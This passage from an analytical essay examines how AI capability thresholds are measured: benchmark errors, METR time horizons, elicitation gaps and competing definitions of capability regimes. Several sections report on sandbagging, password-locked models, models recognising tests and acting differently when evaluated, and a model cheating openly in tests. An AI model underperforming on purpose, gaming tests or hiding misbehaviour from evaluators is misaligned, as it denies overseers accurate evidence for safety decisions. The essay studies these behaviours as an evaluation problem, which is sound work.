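FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Not every error necessarily causes the benchmark to reject a right answer, but the effect of those that do is easy to calculate. If a share e of the questions is faulty, and a model answers a share p of sound questions correctly, then

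score = (1 − e)p + eg,

where g is the chance that the benchmark accepts the model's answer to a faulty question. Suppose that 30 per cent of the questions are faulty and g is zero. A weak model that can solve 10 per cent of sound questions then scores 7, and a strong model that can solve 90 per cent scores 63. The weak model loses 3 points and the strong one loses 27. Faulty questions therefore do the most damage at the top of the scale, where developers usually put their thresholds. With a cut-off at 65 per cent, the strong model would fall short because of the errors alone.

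Tests that use human working time have a similar problem, since people's times are also estimates. The January 2026 update that lengthened GPT-5's horizon also cut METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14 per cent, and accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

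A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a bigger effect, multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3. A model with a reported horizon of four hours could then have a true horizon of 1.7 or 9.2 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

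A model's regime also depends on which tasks are in the test. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on a wider set of tests, some of which call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone on the company's own research had a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models. An evaluator who required a 50 per cent success rate would pass these agents on monitoring and fail them on writing that code.

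### Why a failed test does not show that an ability is missing

A model's elicitation gap is the difference between what it does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Repeating the test reduces uncertainty only about performance under that test's conditions. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3 per cent with that prompt and harness, but the failures are weak evidence of how it would do with others. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a weakness of the model until OpenAI changed two settings.

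A model may also fail a test because someone has trained it to. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews work by Van der Weij and colleagues, who induced language models to do badly on chosen tests while keeping their general abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging. The result shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so without such training.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether evaluators can recover a hidden ability. The researchers trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough, and recovering one hidden ability often brought back others. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers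 could score answers but had no demonstrations.

These results show that fine-tuning is a much stronger test than prompting alone. But fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which evaluators may lack if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert. The researchers had also hidden the abilities through additional training, and an ability that a model conceals for some other reason might be harder to recover.

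### Was the ability revealed or taught?

Fine-tuning creates the opposite risk, that the evaluator teaches the model the ability and then reports that the model already had it. Anwar and colleagues raised the same worry about a prompt that explained how to multiply.

We can test whether training taught a model an ability or brought out one it already had by giving the same training to a model known to lack that ability. Suppose a model refuses every sum, but after 50 demonstrations it gets 98 per cent of new two-digit sums right. A control model with the same design, whose pre-training text contained no arithmetic, needs 5,000 demonstrations to do as well. Fifty demonstrations were not enough to teach addition from scratch, so the first model must already have had most of what it needed to add.

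In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar comparison to measure his own memory. He learned lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and recorded how much less effort it took to learn them again. For the two models, this saving is

1 − (demonstrations the tested model needs / demonstrations the control needs) = 1 − 50/5,000 = 99 per cent.

A model that needed 2,500 demonstrations would have a saving of 50 per cent, and it would be hard to say whether the training had revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. "Partly present" would be a fair description, but an evaluator who must answer yes or no would still need to choose a cut-off.

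Evaluators can also check whether the improvement spreads to tasks that the demonstrations did not cover. If 50 examples of addition also bring back subtraction, the model probably had both already. This check is useful when there is no suitable control, as will usually be true of the strongest models. Developers are unlikely to train a second frontier model without any biology in its training data just for comparison. A smaller or older model could serve as the control, but it would differ in many other ways.

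For a safety decision, it sometimes doesn't matter whether training reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Someone who has a model's parameters and wants a dangerous ability cares how much work it takes to get it, and training on fifty demonstrations takes little work in either case. A developer about to publish a model's parameters might therefore do better to report how much training it took to reach a given score.

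### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Santos-Grueiro writes a model's behaviour as π(a | x, r), the probability of an action a given an input x and a situation r, which is either evaluation or deployment. He calls these situations "regimes", but they are not capability regimes, because the model and its abilities are the same in both. The evaluator sees x and a only during evaluation, so a model that behaves well only in tests can produce the same records as one that always behaves well.

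This can happen only if the model can tell the two situations apart. Needham and colleagues, cited by Santos-Grueiro, found that current models can do so considerably better than chance. The clues can be small, such as the formatting of a prompt or the tools available.

Santos-Grueiro argues that more testing can't solve the problem as long as such clues remain. That is right if the model recognises every test, but less so if it misses some. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and it has a 99 per cent chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. In 100 tests, it has a 63 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of recognising each test, that falls to about 10 per cent. Extra tests help less as models get better at recognising them, and they may not help at all if every test contains the same clue.

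As a remedy, Santos-Grueiro proposes training a model so that its internal representations carry less information about which situation it is in. He tried this on open models with deliberate faults, such as a tendency to write insecure code after a particular trigger. The training reduced the faults without measurably harming the models' usefulness. But in the trigger experiments, a probe could often still detect the trigger from the model's activations after the bad behaviour had gone. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that the method removes the information completely, and artificial faults may be easier to suppress than any that arise in ordinary training.

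Evaluators can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance. When METR tested GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This evidence is useful, but it depends on OpenAI's answers and on how much the written reasoning reveals.

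METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, too. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether its models were behaving better or hiding their misbehavior.

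### Budgets, margins and ranges

The simplest remedy is to publish the conditions along with the score. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled, and already gives the cost of each run. For long tasks, METR chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, runs the model six times on each real task, and checks whether its token budget was large enough. Companies could also explain their corrections. OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it, according to TNW. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested a norm that developers say what changed whenever they revise a score.

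Stating a budget makes a result easier to repeat, but the result still depends on the harness. $20,000 would have paid for Astra's 99.9 per cent run in the Provider Adapter harness, but not for a full run at any effort setting in the Standard harness. Users may also spend more than the evaluator did, or build better tools. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the other software they work with.

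Safety margins allow for some of this variation. A developer worried about models with a 40-hour horizon could add safeguards once a test shows a horizon of 40/6, or about 7 hours. The factor of six comes from Anthropic's early policy, which applied it to scale rather than time. A margin that size would cover ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, but not the factor of 24 between the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Widening the margin to 24 would mean adding safeguards at 1 hour 40 minutes, which GPT-5 had already passed in 2025. Developers need to know roughly how far wrong the test might be to choose a sensible margin, and large errors are often found only after someone tries a new harness.

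Evaluators can also report a range instead of a verdict that the evidence doesn't support. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. That puts the model above a one-hour threshold and below an eight-hour one, but it could be on either side of a three-hour threshold. A company would then need a rule for undecided cases, such as the precaution OpenAI took with GPT-5.3-Codex.

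A range covers only the sources of error that the evaluator included in it. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule, 5 to 40 hours, leaves out both other estimates because it assumes that counting cheating as failure is correct. A range that included uncertainty about how to count cheating would have had to run from 5 hours to more than 270, which is too wide to place Sol on either side of most thresholds a developer might want to use. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading each time horizon together with diagnostic plots that help show whether the test measures what it should.

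## Why is there no agreed definition?

Evaluators would get more consistent results if they agreed on a harness, a budget and a way to score cheating, but they would still have to choose what to measure. The candidate definitions need different kinds of evidence, and for the strongest models most of that evidence is secret.

### Applying the definitions to two models

Olmo 3 7B is an openly documented model with about 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), in autumn 2026 anyone could download, without permission, the versions saved after pre-training and after each main step of post-training. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable, but OpenAI keeps its parameters private, so outsiders can only send it requests.

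| Definition | What an evaluator needs | Olmo 3 7B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in test scores | Scores from a series of models or snapshots | Public | Only for the models OpenAI has released |
| Pre-training loss | Token probabilities on a fixed text, before post-training | Public | OpenAI only |
| Combined scale | Scores on several benchmarks | Public | Public |
| Comparison with people | Human results on the same tasks | Anyone can run the tasks | Anyone with access can run the tasks |
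| Internal representations | Parameters and activations | Public | OpenAI only |
| Stage of training | Training records and snapshots | Public | OpenAI only |
| Developer's threshold | Safety tests and a judgement | Possible with another company's wording | Verdict public, full evidence with OpenAI |
| Legal compute threshold | Number of training operations | About 2.5 × 10²³ | OpenAI's records |

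Outsiders can apply every definition to Olmo, but for Astra they have only test results and OpenAI's own verdict. Safety research most needs to know whether an internal boundary or a training stage predicts anything in dangerous models, but researchers can check this mostly in models that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe.

AI companies may be becoming more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades them out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new criteria and graded some companies for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that companies had been consistently opaque about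 many of these areas for three years.

More openness would not settle the matter, though, because the definitions disagree about Olmo too. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports its scores after three parts of its training:

| Point in training | Tokens so far | Mathematics | Code | Multiple-choice science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main pre-training | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
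| After mid-training | 6.0 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| After training on long documents | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |

Mid-training used less than 2 per cent of the tokens and more than doubled the mathematics score. Anyone who defines regimes by training stage or mathematics score would put a boundary there. Someone who defines them by compute would see almost no change, and total compute is still about one-fortieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Someone who uses the multiple-choice score would also have little reason to draw a boundary, since it rose by only 3 points.

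### Different purposes

People disagree partly because they need a definition for different purposes. A forecaster wants to predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it, so a definition based on compute is attractive even though compute can't explain Olmo's gain in mathematics. A researcher who wants to explain that gain would look for what changed inside the network, which is possible only after training. A regulator needs a line that companies can't easily dispute or avoid.

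Liu, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *ECBD* (2024) that the choice of which capabilities to measure depends on how people will use the result. They borrow this idea from educational testing. Before a school writes a test to find out which students need remedial language classes, it has to decide whether reading comprehension is the right skill to test. Liu and colleagues examined three well-known language benchmarks and found that the designers had often not justified or tested their choices.

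"Frontier AI" has the same problem, although governments already use the term. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no single agreed definition. Some people define frontier models by comparison with the most advanced ones, others by dangerous capabilities, training compute, or a mixture of capability and size. Some critics reject the term as hype. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations that is now two years behind its rivals would be a frontier model under California's compute threshold, but not by comparison with the most advanced models.

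### Competing lists of abilities

People who agree to define regimes by ability can still disagree about which abilities to list. Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025) started from the same theory in *CDT* but produced a very different list. They took 82 narrow human abilities, removed those that don't involve language and those they considered less crucial for models, and added some that suit models, such as breaking a problem into parts. This gave them 16 abilities, which became 18 when they split induction into three because it was too broad to label consistently. Fang and colleagues drew more widely on human cognitive science and arranged their abilities in three layers, from basic to complex.

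| List | Categories | Where memory fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 domains | Three domains, worth 30% of the score |
| Mo and colleagues | 18 cognitive abilities, 33 subject areas, 16 types of task | Removed |
| Fang and colleagues | 14 domains with 91 subskills | In the basic layer, supporting other abilities |

Suppose a developer builds a model that remembers everything it learns from its users. The model's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would go up, but Mo and colleagues' list has no category for this change. On Fang and colleagues' account, better memory might also improve abilities in the higher layers, such as understanding long texts.

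Each list suits its purpose. Mo and colleagues wanted to label training examples, and choosing examples by their labels raised a model's average scores by about 2 points over the baselines. This is evidence that the labels help with picking data, but not that they divide abilities correctly. Fang and colleagues wanted to find neglected areas of research, and they acknowledge that their method of building the layers does not validate the proposed dependencies. Researchers could test a dependency on memory by improving only a model's memory and checking whether the abilities that supposedly depend on it improve more than the others.

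### Do the tests measure the abilities?

Even with an agreed list, evaluators would need tests that measure what is on it. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, from six leading conferences:

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
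| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used random sampling to choose at least some questions | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Most of the 445 papers included a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, so only about 180 papers had a widely accepted one. Of all the papers, 81.3 per cent used exact-match scoring at least partly, which can make steady progress look like a jump.

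A poor choice of questions can also mislead. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

When reviewers assessed 46 of the review's papers twice, their average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The review's percentages are therefore less certain than their decimal places imply, but the overall picture would still be poor unless the errors were very large.

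*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 benchmarks using results from 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but in this study they often did not.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether each model would answer each question correctly. For every pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on two separate ones. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. On average, using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating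 reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

The method can detect a difference when there is one. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless ones. For pairs of these benchmarks, using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject. A benchmark's name can also be misleading. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their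 rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, which could make strong models do well on everything and hide smaller differences. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles showed knowledge and reasoning improving for different reasons. But higher scores on tests labeled "reasoning" are not enough to show that models have entered a new "reasoning regime."

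### Tests that stop being useful

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely outscored the median one.

Saturation makes it hard to confirm a boundary between regimes. Suppose human reviewers start to miss a model's mistakes once it scores 80 per cent on some test. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, researchers would need more models from several developers, some scoring below 80 and some above. If the next generation of models all score between 97 and 99, there will be few new models near the boundary, and the test won't show how far the others are past it.

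A harder test would separate the new models, but someone would then have to work out which score on it corresponds to 80 on the old one. Epoch AI's method of linking benchmarks through models tested on both can help, but the position of the boundary would then depend partly on the linking formula.

### Who benefits from the position of the line?

AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, and they can lose sales or have to pay for extra safeguards if a model crosses one. In aviation, the regulator decides how safe an aircraft must be. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, that would allow one such failure every 20 years on average.

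Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may try to game any classification that brings extra duties. They also review studies of early AI audits, in which the developer often chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor could examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

Companies also measure added risk against different baselines, such as human performance, competitors' models or their own previous model. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in risk. If a company allows each new model to be 5 per cent riskier than the last, the risk will almost double after 14 models.

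Outsiders who can't see the evidence have good reason not to adopt one company's definition as the common standard, though none of this proves that a company has moved a threshold for its own benefit.

### What standards bodies have agreed

Standards bodies have agreed much more about how to manage risk than about how to classify models. Under the general risk standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces any that are too high. ISO and its sister body IEC have also published standards for managing AI and a glossary of AI terms, but Ziosi and colleagues note that most of the AI standards predate general-purpose models and address systems built for narrow tasks.

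The US standards agency, NIST, published a guide to generative AI in 2024, and the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Both call for independent assessors in some circumstances and for monitoring after release. The EU code also requires a safety margin around thresholds, which many companies' frameworks leave out. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies agreed to a set of safety commitments. According to Ravindran and colleagues, these commitments define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard changes with every release.

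Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to carry out what people already agree on. The first type includes two problems about measuring capability. Researchers don't agree on how to keep assessments valid and reproducible as systems improve, or on how to infer real-world effects from those assessments. They also lack consensus on how much access outside assessors should have.

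Thresholds are a different kind of problem. Ziosi and colleagues class the difficulty of tying acceptable risk to actual harm as a conflict with established practice, because other industries start from the probability and severity of an accident, while AI companies start from what a model can do. They class inconsistency between companies as a failure of implementation. If they are right, better measurements alone would not produce common thresholds, because someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and get companies to apply the same rule.

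### Four responses to the disagreement

Some researchers would rather wait for a theory of capability, and the flow of water shows why that could be worthwhile. Smooth flow can start to break down at about 20 centimetres per second in a pipe 1 centimetre wide, but at only 2 centimetres per second in a pipe 10 centimetres wide. An engineer who measured only speed would find a different boundary for every pipe and might conclude that there was no general rule. The Reynolds number combines speed, width and the stickiness of the fluid, and gives roughly the same boundary for all of them. Compute, loss and time horizon might each be part of a similar, undiscovered combination. But Osborne Reynolds found his number in the 1880s by experimenting with dye in pipes, so waiting for a theory is a poor reason to stop testing rough definitions.

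Alternatively, no such combination may exist, and each purpose may need its own definition. Ravindran and colleagues recommend a similar approach to choosing a model, which is to decide what the task requires and then use the smallest model that meets the requirement with a verified margin. A company could likewise define a regime for code review as the range of models for which its reviewers can find, within an hour, at least 95 per cent of the faults planted in a model's code. It could test this directly, and its definition would not have to match a forecaster's. The main drawback is that evidence about a code-review regime would not apply to biology. Companies might also pick whichever definition suited them, unless they had to name it before they saw the results.

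People who have to make decisions now can defend rough thresholds because a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if a model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, so the developer doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. British nuclear regulators allow for uncertainty by using two thresholds. They treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers could use a similar band and do extra testing on models that fall inside it. However, people may start to treat a threshold chosen for convenience as a scientific finding. A researcher who compared models above and below it could then mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference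 in the models.

The most radical response is to drop regimes because ability is continuous. Epoch AI's scale has no clear gaps among the stronger models, and the chance that a training run produces an ability can rise gradually with model size. Governments tax high incomes at higher rates without finding a natural boundary between rich and poor, and developers could likewise tighten safeguards gradually as ability rises. For example, a company could have people check 5 per cent of a model's code when its time horizon is one hour, 10 per cent at two hours and 20 per cent at four.

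A sliding scale would avoid many pointless arguments about models just above or below a line. But danger may not rise as smoothly as ability. If reviewers suddenly began to miss most faults at a three-hour horizon, a sliding scale would respond too slowly. Some decisions also can't be gradual. A company either publishes a model's parameters or keeps them private, so it needs a cut-off for that decision even if it uses a sliding scale for everything else.
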